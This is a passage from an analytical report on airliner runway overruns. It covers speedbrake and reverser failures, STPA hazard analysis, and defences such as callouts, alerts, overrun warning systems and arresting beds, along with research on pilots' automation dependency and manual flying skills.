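The first of these can happen in several contexts, and the pilots would see something different in each:

| Why the speedbrakes have not deployed | What the pilots could see | Similar landing |
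|---|---|---|
| Nobody armed them | Lever in its down position | Midway, 2011 |
| The air/ground signal has not settled on "ground" | Lever still in "armed" | Possibly Miami, 2026 |
| The actuator does not move the lever fully | Lever twitches or stays still | Jackson Hole, 2010 |
| A thrust lever is not at idle | One thrust lever out of place | São Paulo, 2007 |

In a more difficult context, which matches none of these landings, the speedbrakes extend fully and the pilot monitoring correctly calls "deployed", but the aircraft then bounces and the speedbrakes retract. If they do not extend again, the callout is no longer true, and nothing in the normal routine prompts another check.

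The analyst next considers what the pilots might believe in these contexts:

| False belief | How it could arise | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The speedbrakes are up | The lever starts to move and a pilot calls "deployed" | A sign that the panels are fully raised |
| They are about to rise | They have always risen before | A sign that they are overdue |
| Something else explains the weak braking | A reverser is stuck, or the runway is icy | A warning that names the speedbrakes |
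| The other pilot is dealing with it | Both pilots have noticed, but neither has said who will act | A callout that assigns the task |

Pilots cannot fill these gaps by feeling how the aircraft decelerates. The A321 crew that Airbus described mistook a loss of grip for an autobrake fault, and a crew whose speedbrakes were not extended could just as easily blame the runway for the weak deceleration.

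The analyst must also consider cases where the pilots do everything right. They may notice the failure and pull the lever, but a jammed mechanism could still keep the spoiler panels down, and better monitoring would not prevent this.

These scenarios lead to requirements such as the following:

1. The cockpit must show when the panels are fully raised, not just when the lever has started to move.
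2. If the panels are not up within a set time after touchdown, an alert must name the speedbrakes.
3. The alert must not rely only on the air/ground signal that releases the speedbrakes. Otherwise, a false "air" signal could keep the panels down and the alert silent.
4. When deceleration is poor, the pilot monitoring must check the speedbrakes again before helping with another device.
5. Pilots must be able to raise the panels by hand if the automatic actuator fails.
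6. The manufacturer must test whether pilots notice the failure when something else goes wrong at the same time, such as a stuck reverser.

STPA does not supply the time limit in the second requirement, but the arithmetic of stopping can. Suppose again that an aircraft touches down at 140 knots (72 m/s) and slows at 2 m/s² instead of 3 until a pilot raises the speedbrakes. A delay of *t* seconds then adds

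extra distance = *t* × (72 − *t*) / 3 metres

The crew have about 10 seconds to respond with 210 m to spare, but only about four and a half with 100 m. If the alert waits three seconds to avoid going off during a slow but normal deployment, those times fall to about seven seconds and one and a half. An alert is therefore not enough on a short runway. The designer would need to add a second automatic way to raise the panels, or the airline would need to require a longer runway.

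The requirements can also conflict. An alert that sounds after a bounce could prompt a pilot to raise the speedbrakes in the air, which is the second unsafe action on the list. The designer must therefore make the alert cancel when the aircraft leaves the ground again, without relying entirely on the signal treated as unreliable in the third requirement. To help with such problems, Wilkinson and colleagues propose adding a step to STPA that turns unsafe control actions into a sound arrangement of sensors and computers. The step is needed because too few designers have the expertise to do this reliably.

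### Comparing the example with Jackson Hole

The worked example fits the Jackson Hole overrun well because it covers the faulty clutch, the unconfirmed callout and the distraction, all of which the NTSB included in its finding of cause. The first two requirements address the false callout, and the fourth addresses the captain's decision to take over the reverse levers.

The example does not explain why the reversers locked, or why American's pilots did not know how to free them. An analyst would have to find those problems through another unsafe control action, such as continuing to pull reverse levers that have locked. STPA would not have found the loose pin either. It would only have raised the possibility that the actuator would not move the lever, and engineers would still have had to examine the clutch to learn why.

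The close match is very weak evidence for STPA, because most of the contexts and false beliefs in the tables came from the accidents. An analyst working only from drawings of the 757 might have listed dozens of possible misunderstandings without seeing that a lever's first slight movement would matter so much. A fair test would require analysts to examine a system without knowing what had gone wrong with it.

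### A trial by regulators' specialists

An evaluation for the FAA tried to treat pilots as part of the system in a hazard analysis. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes how about 20 specialists from the FAA, EASA, ICAO, NASA and ANAC, Brazil's civil aviation authority, learned and tried STPA. More than 80 percent of them had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment.

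Early participants wrote the evaluation questions before they had reviewed STPA. The specialists then attended workshops and applied the method to real systems that had already been through standard assessments. Each system had shown weaknesses in service, but the organisers did not reveal them until the projects were finished. The specialists could then compare their results with the earlier assessments and with what had gone wrong.

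Thomas and Van Houdt report that the participants found real flaws that professional teams using current methods had overlooked. On each question in the final survey, more than two-thirds of the participants agreed. All of them thought STPA was a stronger way to identify critical assumptions about human factors and automation. Most also thought it would catch the 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice, although some had missed part of the discussion of the 737 MAX accidents.

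The participants recommended trial projects with manufacturers, more training for regulators and official guidance on using STPA in certification. Some wanted STPA to be optional, while others wanted to require it. They also pointed out that a manufacturer that tries a new method and finds new safety concerns has little reason to show them to a regulator, because that could lengthen certification. The FAA did not yet have specific enough criteria for judging an STPA-based submission.

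Hiding the known flaws from the participants was a good choice because it removed much of the advantage of hindsight. But no comparable group spent the same time re-examining the same systems with a conventional method, so some of the discoveries may have come from experienced people looking at the systems again. The evaluation's main text omits the names of the systems and the number of flaws the participants missed, so it gives no success rate. Its surveys are better evidence that specialists found STPA useful than that STPA would prevent accidents.

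Thomas and Van Houdt acknowledge that the projects were small and that nobody tried STPA on a full certification programme. The participants gave their own opinions, not their agencies' official positions. FAA staff recommended a larger project next, in which a joint FAA and industry team would apply STPA with an expert's help.

### Objections and replies

Regulators need to know whether a dangerous failure is rare enough, but STPA does not estimate its probability. Leveson and Thomas reply that software and people do not fail at random in the way that probability calculations assume. One participant in the FAA's evaluation similarly called it misleading to assign a number to human performance. This is a good answer for the captain's callout, since estimates of human error can vary widely, but a poor one for the clutch, because engineers can test a batch of clutches and count how many slip.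 Regulators could sensibly use conventional methods for the clutch and STPA for the callout, and some participants suggested combining the two approaches for large airliners.

Results also depend heavily on the analysts. Chen (2024), in *改进的 STPA 方法及其在复杂系统安全性分析中的应用* ("An improved STPA method and its application to the safety analysis of complex systems"), objects that STPA relies too much on brainstorming, and tests a modified version on an aircraft's wheel brakes. Thomas has developed a more formal way to write scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and to make gaps easier to find. But Thomas and Van Houdt advise every team to include an expert facilitator, a role that typically takes years of experience. Their advice lends some support to Chen's objection, although conventional assessments depend on judgement too.

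The lists can become very long. For the speedbrakes, four contexts and four false beliefs give 16 combinations for a single unsafe action, though some make little sense. Stoll, who applied STPA and the human extension to a solar-powered aircraft, needed 13 tables for the unsafe control actions around take-off alone. The appendix of Stoll's thesis gives detailed loss scenarios for only six of those actions.

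Without a ranking, a designer may struggle to tell which scenarios deserve money and attention. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021) proposes ranking STPA's results by how effectively engineers can mitigate each problem, rather than by a subjective estimate of its likelihood. This would help a team choose between an alert and a change in procedure. But the problem that engineers can mitigate most effectively may not be the one most likely to cause an overrun, so some judgement about frequency is hard to avoid.

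The method's advocates wrote much of the evidence in its favour. Leveson and Thomas state that, in the comparisons so far, STPA found every cause that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. Both co-wrote the wheel-brake comparison. Thomas also wrote the FAA's evaluation with John Van Houdt, one of its sponsors at the agency.

Some evidence comes from people who were less closely involved. MIT summarises a 2022 study in which separate expert teams analysed the same industrial system, one using STPA and the other using HAZOP, a standard method. Neither team knew about the flaws that had already caused trouble in operation. The STPA team found hazardous behaviour by people and automation that the HAZOP team missed. In a 2021 project, staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also used STPA to find real design flaws that other teams had overlooked. However, Thomas was an author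 of both studies.

ICAO (2024) has since published its own guidance on STPA, which shows that aviation officials take the method seriously, but not that it works better than the alternatives. Researchers with no stake in the outcome could test that by giving several teams, using different methods, the same system and the same number of hours. They would need to count the false leads as well as the flaws each team found.

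## Which defences have been tried, and how well do they work?

Procedures and training are the cheapest defences, but they depend on the pilots' attention, which was limited in all five of the US landings. Warnings and automatic braking require less attention. A bed of crushable material beyond the runway requires none, and it has the clearest record because it is obvious when the bed has stopped an aircraft.

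### Callouts that become a reflex

The crew that landed at Little Rock in 1999 had not armed the speedbrakes. The NTSB then asked the FAA to require a callout on every landing, whether or not the speedbrakes had deployed. It also wanted airlines to specify which pilot makes the callout and which one pulls the lever if necessary. The FAA revised its advisory guidance to have both pilots confirm before landing that the speedbrakes are armed, and the pilot monitoring call out their state after touchdown. The NTSB judged this response acceptable and closed the recommendation in December 2003.

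Both steps have since failed. Crews skipped the confirmation at Midway in 2011 and made it incorrectly at Jacksonville in 2019. American had adopted the callout and the Jackson Hole pilots knew the procedure, but the captain's callout was false. The procedure has presumably worked on other landings that no one investigated.

The Flight Safety Foundation described the captain's callout as "reflexive". A callout is supposed to make a pilot look, but pilots say the same words on every landing and nearly always see the same result. alf5071h (2004) warned in a pilots' forum thread, *B737 Manual speed brake abort policy*, that a "deployed" call made on every landing becomes routine and may be given in error. An anonymous post is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it described the problem six years before Jackson Hole.

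Telling pilots to wait a little longer before making the call would not necessarily prevent false calls. The first officer at LaGuardia correctly called "spoilers up" about three seconds after touchdown, and the Jackson Hole captain made his false call at 2.8 seconds. By then the lever had probably returned to "armed", so he was reporting a movement he had seen a second or two earlier. A better rule would be to call "deployed" only while looking at a lever that has reached the end of its travel.

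Airlines could instead have pilots call out only failures, which would make the calls rare enough to stand out but leave silence as ambiguous as it was for American's reversers. The NTSB's version avoids that ambiguity by having pilots call out both success and failure.

Who acts on the callout also matters. American gave that job to the captain. At Jackson Hole the captain was also the pilot monitoring, so his one false belief caused both the check and the remedy to fail.

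After the 2005 accident at Midway, the NTSB asked the FAA to require the monitoring pilot to check and confirm the reversers immediately after touchdown on every landing. This check could well have helped the Midway crew, whose first officer did not look at the reverse levers until about 15 seconds into the landing roll. But the Jackson Hole captain did announce the reversers' status, and the announcement was wrong.

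### The sterile cockpit rule

Since 1981, the FAA's sterile cockpit rule has barred airline crews from non-essential tasks and conversation during taxi, take-off, landing (including the landing roll) and most other flying below 10,000 feet. ICAO's radio manual also advises controllers not to transmit to an aircraft during the landing roll except for safety reasons.

The rule would have made little difference to the five US landings. The crews were occupied with stuck reversers, an unfamiliar autobrake, apparently failed brakes or a skid, and none was chatting on the runway. The rule allows crews to attend to such problems because doing so is part of landing. Most of the distracting conversations in the NASA reports were also about the flight.

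The rule may prevent idle talk so well that investigators find only distractions caused by essential tasks. Either way, it does not help a crew choose between two such tasks, and a captain who hears "no reverse" has about a second to choose.

### Leaving room for a lapse

Another approach is to leave enough runway to allow for pilots sometimes being slow. The 2005 Midway crew thought they had done this. Their laptop program showed a margin of only 40 feet for poor braking, but they believed it had not counted the thrust reversers, which would add several hundred feet. For their model of 737, the program had already counted the reversers, so even the 40-foot margin depended on them, and the crew then neglected them.

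The NTSB urgently recommended that the FAA stop airlines from counting on reverse thrust in these calculations. In June 2006 the FAA announced that it would instead require a landing assessment before every arrival, with an extra 15 percent of distance. Two months later it made this voluntary.

A mandatory margin also works only if someone calculates it. In April 2007, a Pinnacle Airlines regional jet ran off a snowy runway at Traverse City, Michigan. According to the NTSB, Pinnacle required a landing-distance assessment with a 15 percent margin, but the pilots had not done one. When crews do apply the margin, it covers any kind of delay, including ones nobody has thought of.

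### Training

Practice with a new device is probably the easiest kind of training to justify. While Southwest was developing its autobrake procedures, the system distracted some of its check airmen (the pilots who test other pilots) and their first officers so much that they selected reverse thrust late. Pilots told investigators that the difficulty lasted only the first few landings. The NTSB thought the feedback during development should have alerted the airline and the FAA's inspector to the need for a trial period.

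The NTSB also explained why pilots could omit the reversers when the autobrake replaced manual braking. Research suggests that people find it hard to separate actions they have practised as one sequence. A few landings on long, dry runways would probably have been enough to separate the two. The only evidence is what pilots at one airline remembered, but the remedy takes very little effort.

Training for several failures at once is harder to assess. The NTSB recommended it after an engine fire on an American Airlines MD-82 at St. Louis in 2007, and the FAA replied that it was proposing training based on realistic scenarios. The NTSB accepted this in 2010 but asked how anyone would develop the scenarios without a guide to best practice. It repeated the recommendation after Jackson Hole.

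The NTSB was inconsistent about how much such training would have helped there. In the body of its report, it wrote that trained pilots "likely would have" evaluated the situation as a whole, but in its formal findings it wrote only that they "might" have avoided focusing on the reversers. The weaker claim is easier to defend because the report cites no experiment in which this training widened pilots' attention. Pilots can't rehearse every pair of failures, so the benefit depends on their learning a general habit, such as checking the other stopping devices before working on a stuck one. They would also have to remember that habit when surprised, which is hard to practise in a simulator because pilots there generally expect something to go wrong.

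The NTSB has pressed for training in monitoring since a business jet crashed at Pueblo, Colorado, in 2005. In its report on the 2009 Colgan Air crash near Buffalo, it downgraded the FAA's reply to "Open—Unacceptable Response", a label it uses when an agency disagrees with a recommendation or acts too slowly. In 2011 the FAA proposed that pilots practise monitoring and demonstrate that they can do it, but the NTSB objected that the proposal did not require anyone to teach it. The FAA's final rule of November 2013 required monitoring training and gave airlines about five years to introduce it.

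Two of the recommendations from Jackson Hole are more specific. A-12-44 calls for training in recognising when the speedbrakes have stayed down, and A-12-46 calls for guidance from Boeing on freeing locked reversers. Boeing believes the reverser problem can affect only its 757s and 767s with Pratt & Whitney engines. The technique for freeing them is easy to teach, but it includes a five-second wait, which alone uses about 1,200 feet of runway at 140 knots, and the speedbrakes mattered much more than the reversers. Knowing the technique might have helped mainly by giving the captain less to puzzle over.

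A related procedure sets a point in the landing after which pilots should not try to go around. After a Hawker business jet crashed in Minnesota in 2008 while trying to go around from the runway, the NTSB asked manufacturers to define this "committed-to-stop point". For the Hawker, the NTSB suggested the moment when the crew deploy the "lift dump", which does the same job as speedbrakes. According to Aviation Week's *FAA Asks Airlines For ‘Committed-To-Stop Point’ For Landings*, the FAA has since asked airlines to include such a point in their procedures.

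The definition has to be worded carefully. On 21 Air's 767 at Miami, neither the speedbrakes nor the reversers deployed, so a rule tied to the deployment of either would not have required the pilots to keep braking.

### A warning that names the speedbrakes

In its third new recommendation from the Jackson Hole investigation (A-12-45), the NTSB asked the FAA to require newly certified airliner types to have a clear alert if the speedbrakes do not deploy after landing. The NTSB concluded that such an alert would likely have brought the captain's attention back to the speedbrakes. It left out existing types because a new audible alert would be difficult to add to some of them, and suggested that their crews could be trained instead.

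The FAA referred the question to the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, which gave it to a working group of specialists from industry, the pilots' union, NASA and three aviation authorities. The committee's *Ground Spoiler Alerting* (2022) sets out the group's unanimous proposal for a new rule, section 25.704, which would require two alerts. One would activate before landing if the pilots needed to arm the speedbrakes and had not, and the other after touchdown if the speedbrakes failed to deploy.

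The group added the second alert itself. The FAA had asked about landings with unarmed speedbrakes and gave Jackson Hole as an example, although the crew there had armed them. An alert limited to unarmed speedbrakes would not have activated on that landing, but it would have been appropriate for those at Little Rock, Midway in 2011 and Jacksonville.

The proposal sets no time limit for either alert. Manufacturers would have to use a timeline, simulator tests and flight tests to show that an ordinary crew could respond without exceptional skill or alertness. The Jackson Hole crew had at least seven seconds to raise the speedbrakes, so a warning three seconds after touchdown would have left them at least four. That is enough time to pull a lever if they hear the warning, but busy pilots in simulators have missed clearly audible alarms.

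The FAA has not adopted the rule. Its website lists the *Avionics System Harmonization Working Group (ASHWG) Ground Spoiler Alerting Final Recommendation Report* (2022) as "Closed", which may mean only that the committee has finished its work. In June 2026 the agency proposed a broad update of its certification standards for large aircraft. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* lists changes to cabin layouts, emergency exits and the levers that control reverse thrust, but no speedbrake alert. The Department of Transportation's abstract of the proposal does not mention one either.

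Adopting the rule would probably change less than it seems to. The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee expected it to cost very little because many recent designs, which the committee did not name, already have features that meet the rule's intent. The 757 does not have such features, and neither the proposed rule nor the NTSB's recommendation would apply to older aircraft already in service, whose crews most need the help.

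The 737 has a link between its reverse levers and speedbrakes, a backup that does not depend on anyone noticing a failure. The 757 has a similar feature, but it probably could not have helped at Jackson Hole, where the fault was in the clutch between the automatic system and the lever. After the São Paulo accident, Brazilian investigators wanted the Airbus A320's logic changed so that the aircraft would slow down effectively when the crew clearly meant to land, even with a thrust lever out of place.

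### Systems that predict where the aircraft will stop

An overrun warning system compares the aircraft's likely stopping point with the end of the runway. Airbus introduced its version, the Runway Overrun Prevention System, on the A380 in 2009.

During the approach, the system adds the distance the aircraft will cover before touchdown to the distance it will need for braking, and compares the total with the runway's length from a database. It estimates both distances from the aircraft's position, height, weight and ground speed, the wind, and the expected braking on a dry or wet runway. An aircraft that touches down at 160 knots instead of 140 needs about 31 percent more braking distance. If the runway would be too short only when wet, the pilots see a caution. If it would be too short even when dry, they see a red message and, close to the ground, hear a warning to go around.

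After touchdown, the system measures how quickly the aircraft is slowing instead of assuming a braking rate. An aircraft slowing at 2 m/s² from 100 knots (51 m/s), for example, needs about another 660 m to stop. If only 500 m of runway remain, it must slow at about 2.6 m/s², and the system alerts the pilots to use maximum braking and maximum reverse. If the autobrake is on, the system applies maximum braking itself.

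A companion function, Brake to Vacate, is a convenience feature that uses similar calculations. The pilots choose a runway exit before landing, and the system times the braking so the aircraft reaches the exit at a suitable speed. Boeing and Honeywell sell comparable warning products. Honeywell's original SmartLanding is simpler and warns pilots who are too high, too fast or touching down too far along the runway.

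EASA now requires such a system on new large aeroplane designs, under CS 25.705. The system must calculate the stopping point in real time and warn the crew in the air and on the ground. Automatic control of the braking is optional. The original proposal, EASA's *Reduction of runway excursions* (2018), also covered certain newly built aircraft of existing types.

Manufacturers have needed time to comply. The UK Civil Aviation Authority postponed Britain's version of the production rule from 1 January to 30 June 2026 (*Delayed applicability of Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System (ROASS) requirement 26.205(a)*, 2025), then let the exemption expire. EASA has certified Embraer's system for the E-Jet E2, according to AeroTime's *EASA certifies runway overrun alert technology for Embraer E-Jet E2*. The A220, the last Airbus type without such a system, is due to get one in 2027, according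 to BoltFlight's *Airbus A220 Safety Update*.

The United States has no equivalent requirement. The working group on speedbrake alerts "strongly" recommended in 2022 that the FAA adopt the European rule, and a flight-test group had recommended systems of this kind in 2018. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents*, a list updated in September 2026, includes nothing on overrun alerts. A subgroup of another FAA committee, the Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee, wants newly built airliners to warn crews of dangers such as lining up with something that is not a runway, but did not set a starting date.

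#### Would they have helped?

The European rule requires the system to handle only dry and wet runways, but the runways at Jackson Hole, LaGuardia and Midway in 2005 were all snowy. Calculations for wet runways can also overestimate braking. FOD News' *NTSB Orders FAA to Overhaul Wet-Runway Braking Codes* describes an NTSB review of 11 overruns on wet runways between 2008 and 2022, in which heavy rain reduced braking far more than the standard runway codes predicted. A warning calculated for ordinary wet conditions could therefore fail to sound on an approach to a flooded runway. The measurement after touchdown would reveal the problem, but by then it may no longer be safe to go around.

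Overrun warning systems alert pilots that the aircraft will not stop in time, but not why. At Midway in 2005, an instruction to use maximum reverse would have pointed the crew to the step they had forgotten, probably many seconds before the first officer noticed it. At Jackson Hole, the autobrake was already at its highest setting and the captain was already struggling with the reversers. The same instruction could have made matters worse there by directing him back to the reversers instead of to the speedbrakes. An overrun warning therefore does not replace a warning that identifies the speedbrakes.

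There is little independent evidence that the systems prevent overruns, and it would be hard to collect. IATA's figures imply roughly 47 overruns in ten years, or about one for every 8 million flights at 2025 traffic levels. At that rate, equipped aircraft would have to make about 24 million landings without an overrun before such a record had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring by luck. Even then, equipped aircraft would be newer than the rest and might be safer for other reasons. Airlines could get an answer sooner by using their flight data to count how often the warnings sound and see what crews do next.

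Pilots may also come to rely on a system that manages the braking, as they do on automatic speedbrakes. Brake to Vacate often brakes gently at first because the chosen exit is far away. Pilots who use it regularly will learn that weak deceleration just after touchdown is normal, even though it is one of their few cues that the speedbrakes are not deployed. If an overrun warning nearly always sounds when it should, a crew may take its silence as proof that the aircraft will stop in time, much as students relied on the automatic aid in Skitka and Mosier's experiments.

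### Beds that catch the aircraft

The final defence is the arresting bed, formally an engineered materials arresting system. The aircraft's tyres sink into the bed and crush the material, which slows the aircraft quickly. The FAA developed the idea in the 1990s with universities and airport authorities, mainly for runways with little open ground beyond them.

According to FlightLogic Brief's *Engineered Material Arresting System (EMAS)* (2026), a summary of the FAA's account, EMAS beds have stopped 26 aircraft carrying 497 people. One was a chartered 737 carrying vice-presidential candidate Mike Pence, which overran the runway at LaGuardia in 2016 without injuries. The NTSB listed the captain's delay in raising the speedbrakes by hand among the factors that contributed to the overrun.

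Michigan Public's *Cargo jet tried to abort unsteady landing before Miami crash* cites the FAA's claim that the beds have saved around 500 lives. That figure appears to count everyone aboard the aircraft, which overstates the benefit because most overruns kill nobody. All 185 people on the Jackson Hole flight were unhurt after the 757 ran into deep snow with no bed. But the figure also leaves out people on the ground, such as the child who died at Midway in 2005. The NTSB found that the lack of a bed made that accident more severe.

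More than 120 US airports have arresting beds, but Miami's does not, according to WPLG's *MIA not equipped with arresting systems used to stop planes* (2026). Experts told Michigan Public that the airport met the FAA's requirement by keeping at least 1,000 feet clear beyond its runways. In September 2026 the 767 went beyond those 1,000 feet and killed five people in a van. *Not Again* (Schlappig, 2026) reports that in November a FedEx MD-11 overran another of the airport's runways and stopped near the perimeter fence, with no serious injuries.

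An arrestor bed might not have stopped the 767. The FAA's design standard calls for beds that can stop an aircraft entering at 70 knots where practicable, and the 767 left the pavement at 113. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the aircraft had about 2.6 times the energy such a bed is meant to absorb. If the bed had absorbed exactly that design amount, the aircraft would have left it at about 89 knots. The lower speed could still have made a difference to the people in its path.

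Most of the other overruns were slower. The two Southwest 737s that overran at Midway were well below the arrestor beds' design speed and the A320 at Warsaw was just above it, but the MD-82 at Little Rock was too fast. Arrestor beds also don't help an aircraft that veers off the side of the runway, as Delta's MD-88 did at LaGuardia in 2015.

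## Can pilots still take over as automation does more of the landing?

Taking over after touchdown requires little dexterity, because the pilot only has to pull back the speedbrake lever, press the brake pedals hard or lift the reverse levers. It is harder to notice within a few seconds that an automatic device has not worked, and to identify which one. Researchers who study whether automation erodes pilots' skills have mostly tested how accurately pilots fly an approach by hand, but some have also tested how well pilots diagnose a fault.

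### Noticing a fault and working out what it is

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying held up well, although only two said they practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows a pilot how to steer) off. They did much worse when navigating without the flight computer, and only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach (the climb away from an abandoned landing) without a significant error.

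The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly switching off the warnings for those faults. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but fewer worked out what. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots commented on it, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 set off the stall warning, half of them at least four times.

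The captain at Midway in 2011 had a similar difficulty when he quickly sensed weak braking but blamed the brakes.

In a simulator study of 16 pilots, those whose thoughts wandered more from the flight also made more navigation errors. The sample is too small to show that inattention had eroded their skills. The second pilot had also been told not to help, so a real crew might have done better.

A newer US government study, *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, tested 24 Boeing 737 and Airbus A320 pilots, 16 of whom had not flown either type for six months to two years. Knowledge of how the autopilot, autothrottle and related systems work together seemed to fade more readily than other knowledge. Pilots' ability to collect and combine information also seemed more vulnerable than their ability to plan or communicate. Each group had only eight pilots, and the study compared them by time away from flying,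 not by time spent using automation.

### Recent practice matters more than long experience

In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation and performed below the standard for a US airline pilot's licence. Later studies looked at which pilots do worst.

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, had 66 Boeing 737 pilots fly a demanding approach on one engine in a crosswind, without autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. Examiners rated 22 percent of them as tolerable but notably weaker than the rest. All had just passed a licence check in the same simulator, which probably improved their ratings.

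Ebbatson found that the number of approaches pilots had flown by hand in the past month predicted how well they flew, while their total flying hours did not. The link was strongest for airspeed. Pilots with more recent practice held a steadier speed, and practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation between them. Ebbatson compared practice with more than 70 measures of performance and found 12 links, though a few would be expected to arise by chance.

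Poor speed control also affects the landing roll, since a fast touchdown lengthens it.

Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared two groups at a European airline with very different amounts of recent landing practice. The 27 long-haul captains had averaged 3.4 landings each in the previous 30 days, and the 30 short-haul first officers had averaged 16.6. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers strayed further from the approach path than licensing standards allow. The airline assigned nearly all of the pilots to the experiment, so the results do not just reflect confident volunteers. But the captains were also about 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft.

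A larger study, *Flying the Needles* (2016), tested 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets to separate the effects of rank and type of flying. Long-haul pilots again flew less accurately, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school. A captain's thousands of flight hours are therefore weak evidence that he can still perform a skill he has not practiced recently.

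### What is known about stopping by hand

None of these experiments scored how pilots handled the landing roll. Ebbatson's pilots had to abandon the landing. Haslbeck and colleagues had their pilots land by hand, but stopped scoring as the aircraft crossed the start of the runway.

Ordinary flights provide useful but indirect evidence. In *A Study of Normal Operational Landing Performance* (2007), van Es, van der Geest and colleagues analysed recordings of 40,764 landings by one European airline's Boeing 737s and Airbus A320-family aircraft. Pilots left the autopilot and automatic thrust on until touchdown in 511 of them, about one in 80, so the airline's pilots were getting plenty of practice at landing by hand.

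Pilots got very little practice at stopping as hard as possible. Of 14,093 landings by 737s, only three used the autobrake's MAX setting. At that rate, a pilot aboard for 300 landings a year would experience a MAX landing about once every 16 years. The crews at Jackson Hole in 2010 and Midway in 2005 had both selected MAX.

van Es and colleagues found that the autobrake generally slowed aircraft more consistently than pilots did by hand. Landings without it used more runway, but that is poor evidence about skill. The measurement ended where the aircraft turned off the runway, and a pilot heading for a distant exit has no reason to brake hard. The study did not examine landings that needed maximum manual braking.

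One recording shows a failure that a pilot might have had to correct. After a very hard touchdown, the aircraft apparently bounced, the air/ground signal reverted to "air" and the speedbrakes retracted. The aircraft could not slow properly until they extended again, about eight seconds after it first touched the runway. The flight data do not show whether either pilot noticed.

Steering could be another weak point. At one large airline outside Europe, 25 to 30 percent of pilots used significant rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade report on a talk by the training specialist Sunjoo Advani. Pilots also use the rudder pedals to steer and brake on the runway, as the captain at Little Rock had to in a crosswind. It would be worth checking whether the habit continues after touchdown.

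### Asiana 214: waiting for the autothrottle

Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 with 307 people aboard, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three passengers died. The accident happened before the landing roll, but it is a clear example of pilots relying on an automatic system that was no longer doing what they expected.

The aircraft was too high on the approach, and the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that would have made the aircraft climb. He then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The pilot expected the autothrottle to maintain the speed, but this combination put it into a "hold" mode, in which it would not add power however slow the aircraft became. A small display showed the mode, but the crew did not act on it. The speed fell from a target of 137 knots to about 103, and when the crew tried to go around,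 they were less than 100 feet up, too low and slow to succeed.

Haslbeck and colleagues cite the accident as an example of poor manual flying. That is partly fair, since the crew struggled with a visual approach on a clear day. But pushing the thrust levers forward takes no special skill, and the pilots did not realise they needed to. The NTSB attributed their poor monitoring of airspeed to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. It also criticised the system's complexity and how Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training explained it.

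The pilot flying had only 43 hours on the 777, so he may never have properly learned how the autothrottle behaved. Practice at flying by hand would have helped him with the approach, but he also needed to understand when the automation would not control the speed.

### Singapore Airlines 327: a few seconds to take over

On 3 November 2011, Singapore Airlines flight 327, a 777, was making an automatic landing at Munich. The autopilot was following the localiser, a radio beam aligned with the centre of the runway. As the 777 was about to touch down, an airliner taking off ahead disturbed the beam, and the 777 banked and drifted left.

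The crew pressed the go-around switch, but the main wheels had already touched the runway, and the switch has no effect on the ground. The aircraft ran off the left side of the runway, swerved back across it and stopped on the grass on the other side. Nobody was hurt.

In poor visibility, controllers protect the localiser by keeping other aircraft and vehicles away from it. The weather at Munich was good enough that they did not have to. Pilots may still make automatic landings without this protection, but they have to be ready to disconnect the autopilot if the aircraft drifts. A safe landing therefore depended on the crew noticing a deviation a few metres above the runway and choosing the right response within a few seconds.

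The pilots noticed the problem and tried to act, but like the pilots at Warsaw, they gave a command that the aircraft did not accept at that moment. More hand-flying practice might have made them quicker to disconnect the autopilot, but leaving more space behind the departing aircraft would have prevented the disturbance.

### How regulators define and treat "automation dependency"

A working paper for ICAO's 2019 assembly used "automation dependency" to describe pilots who are fully confident of controlling an aircraft's path only when all its automatic systems are on. It attributed the problem to poor knowledge of those systems and a lack of manual flying ability. Dependence has a broader meaning in accident analysis. The Jackson Hole captain, for example, could have relied on the automatic speedbrakes without doubting that he could pull the lever himself.

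A 2022 FAA advisory circular on flight path management, AC 120-123, recommends more training in manual flight and more chances to practise on ordinary flights. The FAA's definition of flight path management covers control of the aircraft's path and energy on the ground as well as in the air, so it includes the landing roll.

EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) also encourages practice but is more cautious about doing it with passengers aboard. The non-mandatory bulletin advises airlines to first consider weather, traffic, workload and crew experience. It notes that some European airlines require full automation except for take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever they can below a certain height.

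Advani's survey of about two dozen airlines found wide support for practising manual flying on ordinary flights, but also that pilots avoid it because they fear flight-data monitoring will flag their deviations. EASA wants airlines to use the same monitoring to judge whether manual flying is safe, so airlines need to convince pilots that small errors during practice will not count against them. The survey is weaker evidence of the "crisis" in Halldale's headline, because it collected managers' views and did not test pilots. About 30 percent of those managers admitted knowing little about their own pilots' proficiency.

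Pilots would need a simulator to practice noticing that the speedbrakes have not deployed, because disconnecting the autopilot on a clear day doesn't give them that practice.

### An aircraft that lands and stops itself

Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020, does more than an airliner's automatic landing system. It chooses an airport, flies there, lands, keeps to the centre of the runway, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. Garmin designed it for small aircraft whose pilots have become incapacitated. A passenger can start it with one button, or it can start by itself.

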